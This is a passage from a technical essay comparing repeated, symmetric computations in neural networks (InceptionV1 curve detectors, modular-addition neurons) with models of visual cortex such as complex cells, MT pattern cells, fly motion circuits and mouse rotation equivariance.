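Chris Olah chose the replacement weights without looking at the original network's. According to his slides, a small Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. Shah gives the total as around 50,000 parameters. The team then showed drawn curves to both sets of detectors, and the hand-written ones responded roughly as the trained ones did across a range of radii and angles. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* also describes the hand-built circuit as reproducing the main findings from the trained network.

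This is stronger evidence than a plausible description of the weights, because detectors built from a wrong or incomplete explanation would probably not have worked. But unlike the natural detectors, the hand-written ones were not robust to colour and texture. InceptionV1 must therefore have further weights that matter for photographs and that the simple account leaves out.

Neither Shah nor Olah's slides give a figure for how much of InceptionV1's accuracy the replacement recovers. We can't estimate it from the drawn curves, which don't test the colours and textures that cause problems for the hand-written detectors. A researcher could measure it by comparing how accurately three versions of InceptionV1 classify photographs: the original, one without its natural curve detectors, and one with the hand-written detectors in their place.

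### Forcing the weights to match

Olah and colleagues found counterparts of several InceptionV1 families in a network with 16 forced rotations. In the half of the network with rotated copies, the weight rule holds by design, so no copy can have its own exceptions to it. These features can therefore form without small irregularities in the weights.

The design forced each feature to have rotated copies, so the existence of the copies isn't evidence. The features' resemblance to InceptionV1's is evidence, because the design didn't determine it. We also can't tell from the untuned network's poor accuracy whether irregular weights help with classification. To find out, a researcher could tune two networks equally well, one with forced copies and one without, and compare their accuracy.

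### Auditing a circuit by averaging its weights

In a trained network such as InceptionV1, the rule is only approximate, so we need to know how much of a circuit it explains. One way is to make the weights exactly symmetric and see what changes:

1. Assign an angle to every unit in both families using its responses to images. If we used the weights to choose the angles, we would make the symmetry look better than it is.
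2. Number the angles and turn every kernel back to the position it would have if the later unit were at 0 degrees. Then average the kernels that have the same angle difference $d$:

$$\bar w_d(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1} W_{j-d\,\to\, j}(R^{\,j}u).$$

3. Turn the averages forward again to get a symmetric set of weights $\bar W$, and calculate the remainder $\Delta = W - \bar W$.
4. Replace $W$ with $\bar W$, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and run it on images that played no part in the earlier steps. Record the change in each later unit's responses and in the network's accuracy on each class.
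5. Repeat the substitution with kernels averaged over randomly chosen groups of the same size, and once more with all these weights set to zero.

For quarter turns, $\bar W$ is the closest symmetric set of weights in terms of squared error, and the squares add up:

$$\lVert W\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar W\rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta\rVert^2.$$

The ratio $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the share of the weights that the symmetry does not explain. At other angles, rotating a kernel requires interpolation, which adds some error.

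We can judge the change in accuracy by comparing it with the controls. For example, suppose a network's accuracy drops from 70 per cent to 60 per cent when we set the weights between the two families to zero. If using the averaged weights instead gives 69 per cent, they recover nine tenths of the loss. This would be good evidence for the symmetry if the random averages recovered only one tenth, but not if they recovered eight tenths.

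The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are unevenly spaced, so few pairs have exactly the same angle difference. We can fit the weights with a smooth function of the difference, such as a constant plus three harmonics, instead of averaging them. If we sum each kernel over its positions, seven numbers describe the 100 weights between ten early and ten late units. The larger filters also read from an intermediate layer with fewer channels. We can approximate the weights between the families by multiplying the weights into and out of that layer. This ignores the step in between that sets negative values to zero, so the test of the network's responses is more reliable than the size of the remainder.

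#### Published tests of this kind

Olah and colleagues describe the weight symmetry but do not report replacing weights with their averages. The hand-written curve detectors come closest, although Olah chose their weights himself instead of averaging InceptionV1's. Researchers have published related substitutions for circuits they found by other means.

Andrade (2025) removed weights from an image network to find a smaller circuit for each category, then measured each circuit's accuracy when it replaced the full network. On new images, the circuits kept on average 90.9 per cent of the full network's accuracy. That figure depends partly on how much loss of accuracy Andrade allowed when choosing the circuits, so it doesn't show the best accuracy a simplified circuit can reach. The same measure would also work for testing averaged weights.

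*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) shows why the rest of the network should stay in place. It kept only the features of one circuit in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and disrupted all the others. Performance was close to that with every feature disrupted, and no better than with a random circuit with the same number of features in each layer. The experiment then restored the other features, starting with the most active. With the random circuit, performance stayed near the baseline however many features were restored. The real circuit therefore seems to be necessary but not sufficient. Averaged curve weights tested in an otherwise disabled network could likewise fail, even if the symmetry were perfect.

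### Exceptions that a small remainder can hide

Even if the remainder is small, one unit may have an extra role. Suppose that in the four-angle example, the early unit at 90 degrees excites the late unit at 0 degrees with a weight of 0.4 instead of 0. The other three weights with the same angle difference are still 0, so the average of the four is 0.1. Subtracting this average leaves a remainder of 0.3 for the changed weight and −0.1 for each of the other three. The remainder's sum of squares is $0.09 + 3 \times 0.01 = 0.12$, only 2.3 per cent of the total of 5.16.

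If the early unit at 90 degrees has an activation of 10 and the others are inactive, the late unit at 0 degrees responds with 4. With the averaged weights, it would respond with 1. Averaging also spreads the exception to the other late units, each of which now responds with 1 to a curve it did not respond to before. We can find the source by summing the squared remainders separately for each late unit, which gives 0.09 for the unit at 0 degrees and 0.01 for each of the others.

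An exception can also come from outside the family. For example, a detector of red patches might excite only one of the late curve detectors. We would miss this if we checked only the weights from early curve detectors to late ones, so we have to include all the inputs to the later units and treat inputs without a preferred angle as invariant.

The size of a weight is a poor guide to its importance anyway, because its effect also depends on how active the input is. A better measure for late unit $j$ is the average squared change in its input,

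$$\operatorname{mean}_x\Big[\sum_k \Delta_{k\to j}\,r_k(x)\Big]^2,$$

where the sum runs over all its inputs $k$ and, in a convolutional network, over their positions. This ignores irregular weights that cancel out in practice and gives more weight to those from very active units.

But an average over images can hide a rare role too, and in *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues argue that any second function of the curve detectors would have to be rare. Overall accuracy can also hide such a role. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so if the substitution cut accuracy on one class from 80 per cent to zero, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.08 percentage points. It therefore helps to sort the images by how much the substitution changes each late unit and look at the most affected ones. If those images share something other than a curve, such as a texture or a particular object, the unit probably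 has an extra role.

An extra role may also belong to another feature that the layer stores in the same units. Gorton found that at least some neurons in InceptionV1 that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features, so irregular weights from such neurons are not necessarily noise. In that case we can audit the weights between features instead of units. If $d_k$ is the direction of an SAE feature in the earlier layer and $e_j$ is the direction that the SAE of the later layer uses to detect its feature, the weight between them is approximately

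$$W_{k\to j}(u) = e_j^{\top}\,W(u)\,d_k,$$

where $W(u)$ contains the weights between all units at offset $u$. An exception that disappears in this description was probably due to superposition. If it remains for SAEs trained with different seeds, it is more likely to be a real difference between the copies.

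## Explaining later visual areas from an early shared computation

Researchers can read the weights between two families of neurons in InceptionV1, but nobody has measured the corresponding weights in most brains, so neuroscientists infer them from responses. They build a model in which a later neuron adds up copies of one early computation, then adjust the weights on the copies until the model predicts the later neuron's recorded activity. If the early neurons are copies, the model needs one filter and a list of weights rather than a separate filter for every input, so it can learn them from a fairly short recording.

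### Complex cells as pools of shifted simple cells

Hubel and Wiesel also found *complex cells* in V1. Like a simple cell, a complex cell responds best to lines at one angle, but it responds to them at many positions in its receptive field, which has no distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell combines the outputs of simple cells that have the same preferred angle but different positions.

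The standard mathematical version is the *energy model*, which Adelson and Bergen introduced in 1985. It squares the outputs of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart and adds them. Take stripes with brightness $A\cos(kx-\varphi)$, where $A$ is the contrast, $k$ sets the spacing, and the phase $\varphi$ is the position within the cycle. Let the filters be

$$e(x) = w(x)\cos kx, \qquad o(x) = w(x)\sin kx,$$

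where $w$ is a symmetric envelope that fades out on both sides. Since $\cos(kx-\varphi) = \cos\varphi\cos kx + \sin\varphi\sin kx$, the filter outputs are

$$L_e = A\,C\cos\varphi, \qquad L_o = A\,S\sin\varphi,$$

with $C = \sum_x w\cos^2 kx$ and $S = \sum_x w\sin^2 kx$. The mixed terms vanish because $w(x)\cos kx\sin kx$ has opposite signs to the left and right of the centre. If the envelope spans at least a full cycle, $C$ and $S$ are almost equal, so

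$$L_e^2 + L_o^2 = A^2C^2(\cos^2\varphi + \sin^2\varphi) = A^2C^2.$$

The phase has dropped out. The contrast, spacing and angle of the stripes still matter, because they change $A$ or $C$.

Simple cells can't fire at a negative rate, so one cell can transmit only the positive part of a filter's output. But two cells with opposite filters can share the work, because $\max(0,L)^2 + \max(0,-L)^2 = L^2$. The energy model therefore needs four simple cells, with phases 90 degrees apart. With $AC = 1$, they respond as follows:

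| Phase of the stripes | Cell at 0° | Cell at 90° | Cell at 180° | Cell at 270° | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 225° | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

This is an equivariant-to-invariant circuit, and the idea works for other groups too. Zhang, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2014), in *A Deep Representation for Invariance And Music Classification*, describe a complex cell as a unit that pools over the orbit of a stored pattern $t$:

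$$\mu(x) = \sum_g \eta\big(\langle x,\, g t\rangle\big),$$

where $\langle x, gt\rangle$ is the match between the input and one transformed copy of the pattern, and $\eta$ is a nonlinear function. If we transform the input by $h$, each match becomes $\langle hx, gt\rangle = \langle x, h^{-1}gt\rangle$ (for transformations such as shifts, which preserve these products). As $g$ runs through the group, so does $h^{-1}g$, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. With squaring for $\eta$, this gives the energy model. Without any nonlinearity it would be useless for the four phases, since opposite filters would always cancel.

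A real cell covers only part of the visual field, so it pools over a limited range of shifts and is only partly invariant. More invariance isn't always better. When Zhang and colleagues used the same pooling to sort music into genres, pooling over patterns stretched or compressed in time reduced the error from 35.5 to 22.0 per cent, and pooling over small shifts in time reduced it to 16.5. Adding pitch shifts raised it to 18.0, perhaps because pitch helps to identify a genre.

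### Fitting one repeated filter

The energy model fixes the number of filters and gives them equal weight. Vintch, Movshon and Simoncelli (2015), in *A Convolutional Subunit Model for Neuronal Responses in Macaque V1*, let the data determine how widely each cell pools. Their model predicts a neuron's firing rate as

$$r = F\Big(b + \sum_c\sum_m w_c(m)\; h_c\Big(\sum_i k_c(i)\,x(m+i)\Big)\Big).$$

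Here $k_c$ is a small filter that the model repeats at every position $m$, and each copy is a *subunit*. The function $h_c$ acts on the output of each subunit, and $w_c(m)$ is the weight of the subunit at position $m$. The index $c$ labels two channels, one excitatory and one suppressive, each with its own filter. The constant $b$ shifts the total, and $F$ turns the result into a firing rate. In the full model the filters also extend over time.

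To fit the model, Vintch and colleagues alternated between two steps. They held the filters fixed while they fitted $h_c$ and $w_c$, then held those fixed while they improved the filters by gradient descent. They used 52 V1 neurons from an earlier study, which had seen flickering bars, and 38 new ones, which saw flickering pixels. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and measured spike counts on data withheld from the fit:

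| Model | Bars | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Energy model | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Spike-triggered covariance | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Subunit model | 0.29 | 0.27 |

These correlations are low partly because spike counts vary from one trial to the next. For some neurons, Vintch and colleagues showed the same 25-second pixel stimulus twenty times and used the average of 19 trials to predict the remaining one. The subunit model predicted responses 76 per cent as well as this average did, compared with 49 per cent for spike-triggered covariance.

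*Spike-triggered covariance* finds filters by comparing the stimuli that preceded spikes with all the stimuli shown. It does not assume that the filters are copies of one another, so it has more to estimate and generalizes less well. For the bars, it has to estimate 32,896 distinct entries in a table of covariances between 256 stimulus values, while a subunit filter has 64 weights. Its accuracy on new data was 67 per cent of its accuracy on the training data, compared with 96 per cent for the subunit model.

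Assuming that the inputs are copies makes it easier to fit a model to a limited recording. The result is weaker evidence that the inputs are exact copies, because a flexible model that overfits can predict worse than a simpler one that is slightly wrong. Vintch and colleagues accept that the flexible model might do as well or better with more data.

For an example simple cell, the model's fitted pooling weights were concentrated in a small region, and it passed mainly positive filter outputs. For an example complex cell, the model pooled over a much larger region and responded about equally to positive and negative outputs, roughly as squaring would. Among the neurons tested with bars, more complex cells tended to have larger pooling regions relative to the filter, with a correlation of 0.42. Simple and complex cells can therefore share a filter and differ only in how they pool its copies.

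Visual systems rarely encounter flickering noise, though. *Divisive normalization*, which the subunit model leaves out, seems to matter more for ordinary images. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, a model with normalization outperformed a subunit model at predicting how 166 monkey V1 neurons responded to natural images and textures. It closed about half of the gap to the best available models.

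### How area MT follows a moving pattern

The middle temporal area (MT) of the monkey's cortex specialises in motion, and many of its neurons respond to the direction in which a whole pattern moves. V1 cells can't do this, because a stripe that slides along its own length looks the same. Within a small receptive field, only the motion at right angles to the stripe is visible. If a pattern moves at speed $v$ in direction $p$, an edge whose perpendicular points in direction $d$ appears to move at

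$$v\cos(d-p).$$

For example, two sets of stripes that each drift at 1 degree per second, one 60 degrees above rightward and the other 60 degrees below, combine into a *plaid* that moves right at 2 degrees per second. V1 cells respond to the separate sets of stripes, so a V1 cell narrowly tuned to rightward motion may barely respond to the plaid. In MT, *component cells* also respond to the separate sets, while *pattern cells* respond to the plaid's direction.

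*A Model of Neuronal Responses in Visual Area MT* (Simoncelli and Heeger, 1998) explains pattern cells by applying one computation twice. Each stage takes a weighted sum of its inputs, sets negative values to zero, squares the result and normalizes it. The V1 stage has filters for 28 combinations of orientation and speed, repeated at every position. Complex cells average the responses of these filters over small regions. An MT cell that prefers speed $v$ in direction $p$ gives positive weights to complex cells whose preferred speed in their preferred direction $d$ is close to $v\cos(d-p)$, and negative weights to those whose preferred speed is far from it.

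Simoncelli and Heeger derived these weights from the geometry and set the remaining constants by hand so that the model roughly matched published data. This showed that the scheme could work, but not which weights any particular neuron uses.

#### Fitting the weights cell by cell

Rust, Mante and colleagues (2006), in *How MT cells analyze the motion of visual patterns*, fitted such a model to 50 individual MT neurons. Their V1 stage has 12 units with preferred directions 30 degrees apart. All the units have the same tuning width, so they form a family under rotation by 30 degrees. The procedure was:

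1. Show the monkey a new stimulus every 160 milliseconds, made by adding six gratings drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from 12 directions. This gives 12,376 possible stimuli.
2. Guess three numbers for the V1 stage: the tuning width and the strengths of two kinds of normalization. Calculate how the 12 units would respond to each stimulus.
3. Use regression to find the weights on the 12 units that best predict the neuron's spike counts.
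4. Fit a final function that turns the weighted sum into a firing rate.
5. Repeat with other guesses for the V1 stage and keep the best fit.

Rust and colleagues then used the fitted model, without adjusting it further, to predict each cell's responses to single gratings and plaids. The model captured the main features of five example cells' responses, from the most component-like cell to the most pattern-like. It also predicted a *pattern index* for each of the 50 cells. This index is positive if a cell follows the plaid and negative if it follows the plaid's component gratings. The predicted indices agreed well with the measured ones.

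#### What the weights showed

Component cells had a narrow range of positive weights. Pattern cells had positive weights over a wide range of directions, and strong negative weights for directions roughly opposite to the preferred one. We can see why this works by writing a cell's response to one grating in direction $d$ as a sum of harmonics,

$$G(d) = \sum_m g_m\cos(md),$$

ignoring normalization and the final nonlinearity for now. A plaid that moves in direction $p$ has components at $p+\alpha$ and $p-\alpha$, so the response to it is

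$$G(p+\alpha)+G(p-\alpha) = \sum_m 2\cos(m\alpha)\,g_m\cos(mp).$$

With $\alpha = 60$ degrees, the plaid multiplies the harmonics by these factors:

| Harmonic $m$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose a cell's weights follow a single cosine, positive within 90 degrees of its preferred direction and negative beyond. The weights then contain only the first harmonic, and the cell responds to the plaid exactly as it does to one grating moving in direction $p$. Other plaid angles change the height of the tuning curve but not its shape. Narrow weights contain strong higher harmonics, which change sign or double for the plaid, so the single peak splits into two. Without the negative weights, there would also be a constant part, which doubles for a plaid.

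Real weights aren't perfect cosines, and Rust and colleagues found that pattern cells also rely on normalization. In their model, each V1 unit's response is divided both by the activity of all the units and by its own. Dividing by its own activity makes strong responses level off. For example, if a response of $r$ becomes $r/(1+r)$, a strong grating that drives one unit at 2 gives $2/3$, while a plaid that drives two units at 1 each gives $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$. An MT cell with equal weights on these units therefore responds more to the plaid. Several of the recorded cells responded more strongly to some plaids than to their preferred grating at the same contrast. For the most pattern-like example cell, the model without normalization had broader tuning for gratings than for plaids, although the cell's tuning was similar for both.

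Together, five numbers from each fit explained 58 per cent of the variation in the pattern index. The share of strong positive weights was the best predictor, followed by the share of strong negative ones. Division by a unit's own activity fell just short of significance alongside these two, but it was significant when only the V1 properties were included. In a separate set of 183 MT cells, pattern cells tended to have broader direction tuning, as we would expect if they pool over more directions. But the correlation was only 0.38, so breadth alone does not reliably identify pattern cells.

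The distribution of the pattern index had a single peak, with no gap between component and pattern cells. MT cells therefore seem to combine a common set of components in continuously varying proportions, as in V1. Rust and colleagues fitted each cell separately, so they did not assume that cells with different preferred directions had the same weights.

The later study *Compound Stimuli Reveal the Structure of Visual Motion Selectivity in Macaque MT* fitted a more general model that also includes speed. It found that each MT neuron combines edge motions consistent with one velocity, which supports the geometry that Simoncelli and Heeger had assumed.

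Responses to plaids could have another explanation because, as *Pattern Motion Processing by MT Neurons* describes, the points where the stripes cross move in the same direction as the plaid. A neuron that only followed these crossings could be mistaken for one that combines the stripes' motions.

### From orientation to texture

V2 receives much of its input from V1, so it offers a similar test. In *Origin and Function of Tuning Diversity in Macaque Visual Cortex*, Goris, Simoncelli and Movshon (2015) measured how V1 and V2 cells responded to mixtures of orientations. They fitted the responses with a model that combines filtering, suppression and a nonlinear output, and attributed the diversity of orientation selectivity to differences in these components between neurons.

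Recognising textures requires another step. Vintch and colleagues mention proposals that pools of subunits could represent local variances and covariances, which would help. For example, suppose two textures are each sampled at ten places. In the first, horizontal and vertical stripes cross at five places and the other five are blank. In the second, five places have horizontal stripes and the other five have vertical ones. Let $H$ and $V$ be the energy-model responses to horizontal and vertical stripes, each 1 where its stripes are present and 0 elsewhere.

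$H$ and $V$ each average 0.5 for both textures, so a later neuron that takes a weighted sum of these averages can't distinguish the textures, whatever its weights. But if a neuron adds $H$ and $V$ at each place, squares the sum and then averages over places, it gets 2 for the crosses and 1 for the separate stripes. The difference comes from the term $2HV$, which is non-zero only where both orientations occur. Repeating V1's weighting, squaring and pooling can therefore produce selectivity for texture. A curve detector would also need to keep its pools small, because a curve depends on where each orientation occurs.

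### The fruit fly, where the wiring is known

Researchers have used electron microscopes to map the connections between neurons in the fruit fly, producing what is called a *connectome*. The fly's eye has roughly 750 facets in a hexagonal grid, and much of the same circuitry repeats in a column behind each facet. Two classes of motion cells, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones, each have four subtypes that prefer forward, backward, upward and downward motion. This set of subtypes repeats across the eye.

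*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) builds a network from this wiring in which all copies of a cell type share parameters. The weight between two cells depends on their types and on how many columns apart they are, as in a convolutional kernel. A connectome shows which cells connect, but not how strongly a synapse affects its target or how quickly a cell responds, so these must be fitted. Fitting them separately for each column in an eye with 750 columns would require 750 times as many parameters.

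The repetition across columns is a translation family. The wiring for upward motion can't be an exact quarter-turn copy of the wiring for forward motion, because a hexagonal grid looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees but not 90. The wiring for upward and downward motion could be exact copies, since a half turn maps the grid onto itself. A model that treats the subtypes for the four directions as separate cell types doesn't have to assume these symmetries, so it can be used to look for them.

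Wiring can also reveal families of neurons that nobody has recorded. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred receptive fields from the connections of three Dm3 cell types and three TmY cell types, and predicts that these cells encode the local orientation of an image. On a hexagonal grid, a line has an orbit of three, because turning it in 60-degree steps gives three orientations before it repeats at 180 degrees. Each set therefore has as many types as a complete family would, although confirming that the types are copies of one another would take recordings.

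### Rotation in mouse visual cortex

Most of the models above pool over position or combine directions of motion. *Bridging tuning and invariance with equivariant neuronal representations*, a preprint from the Janelia Research Campus, examines how responses across the mouse's visual areas change when a whole image rotates. It proposes that rotating the image rotates the population's response in a corresponding way. This account can describe populations that distinguish orientations sharply, ignore them, or fall anywhere in between.

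A population of three units is enough to show how. Let its response to an image rotated by $\theta$ be

$$r(\theta) = (c,\; a\cos\theta,\; a\sin\theta).$$

The first unit is invariant and the other two rotate with the image. The cosine similarity between the responses to the upright and rotated images is

$$\frac{c^2 + a^2\cos\theta}{c^2+a^2}.$$

Turning the image upside down gives a similarity of −0.5 if $c^2 = 1$ and $a^2 = 3$, and 0.5 if $c^2 = 3$ and $a^2 = 1$. Both populations are exactly equivariant, but the second is more invariant. Responses could therefore become gradually more invariant from one brain area to the next while still carrying information about the angle.

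The preprint reports this trend in mouse visual cortex. Responses were both tuned and invariant in all four recorded areas, and became more invariant in higher areas. Hoeller, Zhong and colleagues (2025) published the data in *Calcium imaging data for "Equivariant neuronal populations enable simultaneous tuning and invariance"*. The recordings come from three mice shown 92 objects at 15 orientations and in two views, or 2,760 images. With 10,200 trials, each image appeared fewer than four times on average, so the data are better suited to drawing conclusions about populations than to testing whether two particular neurons are copies.

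Common convolutional networks also became more invariant in later layers, but the preprint found that they were not rotation-equivariant. Bruintjes and colleagues had found rotated versions of features in separate channels. Both findings can be true, because a channel may have a recognisable rotated counterpart even if the layer as a whole is not equivariant.

Rotation seems to be harder for the brain than changes in size or position. Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, recorded from the inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late visual area involved in recognising objects. They chose changes in size, position and rotation that altered the image by similar amounts. IT neurons generalised across size and position more strongly, and sooner after the image appeared, than across rotation. For rotation in three dimensions, *Rotation Equivariance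 in Primate IT Cortex* (2024) proposes that equivariance may explain IT responses better than invariance, because the responses also carry information about an object's position, pose and size. However, turning an object in depth brings hidden surfaces into view, so the new image isn't a function of the old one, and $f_g(x) = f(g^{-1}x)$ can't hold exactly.

### A good fit does not reveal the wiring

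The main objection to these models is that different circuits can produce the same responses. Take the energy model and replace its two filters with $(e+o)/\sqrt2$ and $(e-o)/\sqrt2$. The sum of squares becomes

$$\tfrac12(L_e+L_o)^2 + \tfrac12(L_e-L_o)^2 = L_e^2+L_o^2,$$

so the response to every image is unchanged, although each new filter has a different phase from the old ones. The complex cell's responses can't tell us which pair it uses. It may not use simple cells at all. Simoncelli and Heeger mention evidence that complex cells receive their input directly from the lateral geniculate body, and point out that their model could compute the same responses that way.

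The negative weights in MT have the same problem, because the connections from V1 to MT are excitatory and Rust and colleagues know of no anatomical pathway that would carry the inhibition directly. They suggest that the inhibition comes from other neurons within MT, or that V1 cells with opposite preferences inhibit each other before the signal leaves V1. They present the model as a description of the computation, with 12 units representing many thousands of neurons.

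The fitted V1 stage doesn't closely match real V1 cells. Its tuning widths ranged from 10 to 29 degrees, while V1 cells known to project to MT have widths from about 11 to 74 degrees. The model's units reached half their maximum response at an average contrast of 3 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for measured cells. Rust and colleagues consider the model plausible because its values fall within the measured ranges, but the differences in the averages suggest that the V1 stage also includes the effects of processing that happens elsewhere.

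Some evidence comes from the connections themselves. Researchers can identify V1 cells that project to MT by stimulating MT and checking whether an impulse travels backwards to the cell. V1 cells identified this way are selective for direction, as the models assume. MT also receives input from other areas, but most or all of that input depends on V1.

*Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering* inferred subunits in the monkey retina from the responses of ganglion cells alone. The subunits were compact regions of each receptive field that probably correspond to groups of bipolar cells, which provide input to ganglion cells. Neighbouring ganglion cells shared some of the subunits. The study also measured how nonlinear the subunits were by showing the cells images to which a purely linear receptive field would not respond.

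The MICrONS dataset combines recorded activity in mouse V1 with the wiring of the same tissue. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, which found the two-part receptive fields, used it to compare connected neurons. Neurons were more invariant than the neurons that provided their input, as expected if neurons pool their inputs. But this doesn't show that the inputs to one neuron are shifted copies of each other. A more direct test would be to align the functional embeddings of all the known inputs to an invariant neuron and check whether they match each other more closely than those of other nearby neurons do.

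Even with a complete wiring diagram, researchers need experiments that change neural activity. If one neuron drives two others, the responses of those two will be correlated, and a regression may assign a large weight between them even if they aren't connected. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes a way to estimate how strongly one fly neuron affects another, and the estimate remains reliable when unrecorded neurons influence both. It also notes that researchers still have to perturb the brain to find out how far activity spreads.

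For MT, an experimenter could silence the V1 cells that prefer a direction 60 degrees from a pattern cell's preferred direction. The pattern cell's response to its preferred grating should hardly change, because those V1 cells barely respond to that grating. Its response to a plaid whose components move 60 degrees to either side of its preferred direction should drop substantially if it combines signals from the two sets of stripes. The response should mostly remain if the cell instead tracks the points where the stripes cross, using V1 cells that prefer the plaid's own direction.

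## Shared computations in networks that do arithmetic or process text

Any image can be rotated, shifted or resized, but turning a pair of numbers or a sentence by 45 degrees means nothing. For networks that take such inputs, we need some other transformation to test whether two units are transformed copies of each other. Arithmetic has exact ones, but text has only partial substitutes, and the evidence for families of such units is weaker in text networks.

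### Neurons that add on a circle

*Modular addition* wraps around at a fixed number $n$, the modulus, like the hours on a clock. With modulus 13, 9 + 7 = 3, because 16 divided by 13 leaves a remainder of 3. Researchers like to train small networks on this task because they can test every input. The network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and scores each of the $n$ possible answers.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that most neurons in the first hidden layer follow one formula. Before the network sets negative values to zero, such a neuron has the activation

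$$c(a-s_A) + c(b-s_B), \qquad \text{where } c(x) = \cos\frac{2\pi fx}{n},$$

and its weight to the answer $k$ is proportional to $c(k-s_A-s_B)$. The frequency $f$ is the number of cycles that each cosine completes as its input runs through all $n$ numbers. The phases $s_A$ and $s_B$ are inputs at which the cosines peak. For example, a neuron with phases 2 and 4 responds as strongly as it can to 2 + 4, and it then raises the score for 6 the most.

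Two neurons that differ only in phase are copies up to a shift of $a$ and $b$. Neurons with different frequencies can look unrelated, because no shift turns a wave with five cycles into a wave with one.

### Relabelling the numbers

Take modulus 13 and a neuron with frequency 5 and both phases at 0. The part of its activation that depends on $a$ jumps up and down:

| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
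|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | −0.75 | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.97 | 0.89 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.89 | −0.97 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.75 |

Now list the same numbers in steps of 8, wrapping around at 13:

| $a$ | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.75 | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.75 | −0.35 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.89 |

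In this order the neuron completes a single smooth cycle, exactly like a neuron of frequency 1. The right step is 8 because $5 \times 8 = 40$ leaves a remainder of 1, so each step moves the wave forward by one thirteenth of a cycle. In general, the step $d$ is the number for which $fd$ leaves a remainder of 1, and if $h(x) = \cos(2\pi fx/n)$, then $h(dx) = \cos(2\pi x/n)$. (The definition that McCracken and colleagues print multiplies by the inverse of $d$ instead, which gives a frequency of $f^2$. The slip does not show for modulus 13 and frequency 5, because 25 leaves the same remainder as −1 and a cosine ignores the sign. But it would turn a frequency of 2 into 4.)

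Relabelling can serve the same purpose as rotation did for images because it preserves addition, since $8(a+b) = 8a + 8b$, and because multiplications by 1 to 12 modulo 13 form a group. If $F(a,b)$ is the neuron of frequency 1, the neuron of frequency 5 computes $F(5a, 5b)$. This matches the formula $f_g(x) = f(g^{-1}x)$, where $g$ is multiplication by 8 and $g^{-1}$ is multiplication by 5. If we also allow shifts, all neurons of this kind for modulus 13 belong to a single family, and each member can be identified by three numbers.

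If the modulus isn't prime, relabelling the numbers can't turn some frequencies into others. For $n = 91 = 7 \times 13$, a neuron of frequency 35 repeats every 13 numbers, so it responds equally to seven different values of $a$. Its pattern is that of the neuron in the table, repeated seven times. A neuron of frequency 8 repeats only after 91 numbers, so no relabelling turns one into the other. McCracken and colleagues still compare them by merging the numbers that give the same response and relabelling the resulting groups. That makes the waves look the same, but strictly speaking the neurons belong to different families.

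### How a cluster finds the sum

A *cluster* contains all the neurons with one frequency. Suppose it has one neuron for every pair of phases, $n^2$ in total. Let $c$ be the same cosine as before, and write $\sigma$ for the function that each neuron applies to its activation. The cluster's contribution to the score of answer $k$ is then

$$O(k) = \sum_{s_A,\,s_B} \sigma\big(c(a-s_A)+c(b-s_B)\big)\; c(k-s_A-s_B).$$

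Because the sum runs over all phases, we can count them from the inputs instead of from zero. With $p = s_A - a$ and $q = s_B - b$,

$$O(k) = \sum_{p,\,q} \sigma\big(c(p)+c(q)\big)\; c(k-a-b-p-q).$$

The inputs now appear only through $a+b$. We can expand the last cosine into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels, because $(p,q)$ and $(-p,-q)$ contribute opposite amounts, which leaves

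$$O(k) = A\cos\frac{2\pi f(k-a-b)}{n}, \qquad A = \sum_{p,\,q}\sigma\big(c(p)+c(q)\big)\,c(p+q).$$

If $A$ is positive, the score is highest at the correct sum. The function $\sigma$ has to be nonlinear, because $A$ would be zero if $\sigma$ returned its input unchanged. For the usual $\sigma$, which sets negative values to zero, $A$ is about 0.14 for each neuron in the cluster.

The argument relies on the neurons being copies. Changing $a$ and $b$ only changes which neuron gives which response, and the output shifts with the sum. McCracken and colleagues looked for this shift in a trained network and found that increasing both inputs by 2 moved the clusters' outputs by approximately 4.

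One cluster is not enough to pick the answer reliably. With modulus 13 and frequency 5, an answer that is wrong by 5 scores 0.89, almost as much as the correct one. Adding clusters with other frequencies separates them, as the total scores show when every cluster has $A = 1$:

| Distance from the correct answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 5 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.97 | 0.89 | −0.35 |
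| Frequencies 5 and 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −1.33 | 0.14 | −1.33 |
| Frequencies 5, 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.33 | −0.28 | −2.07 | 0.26 | −0.44 |

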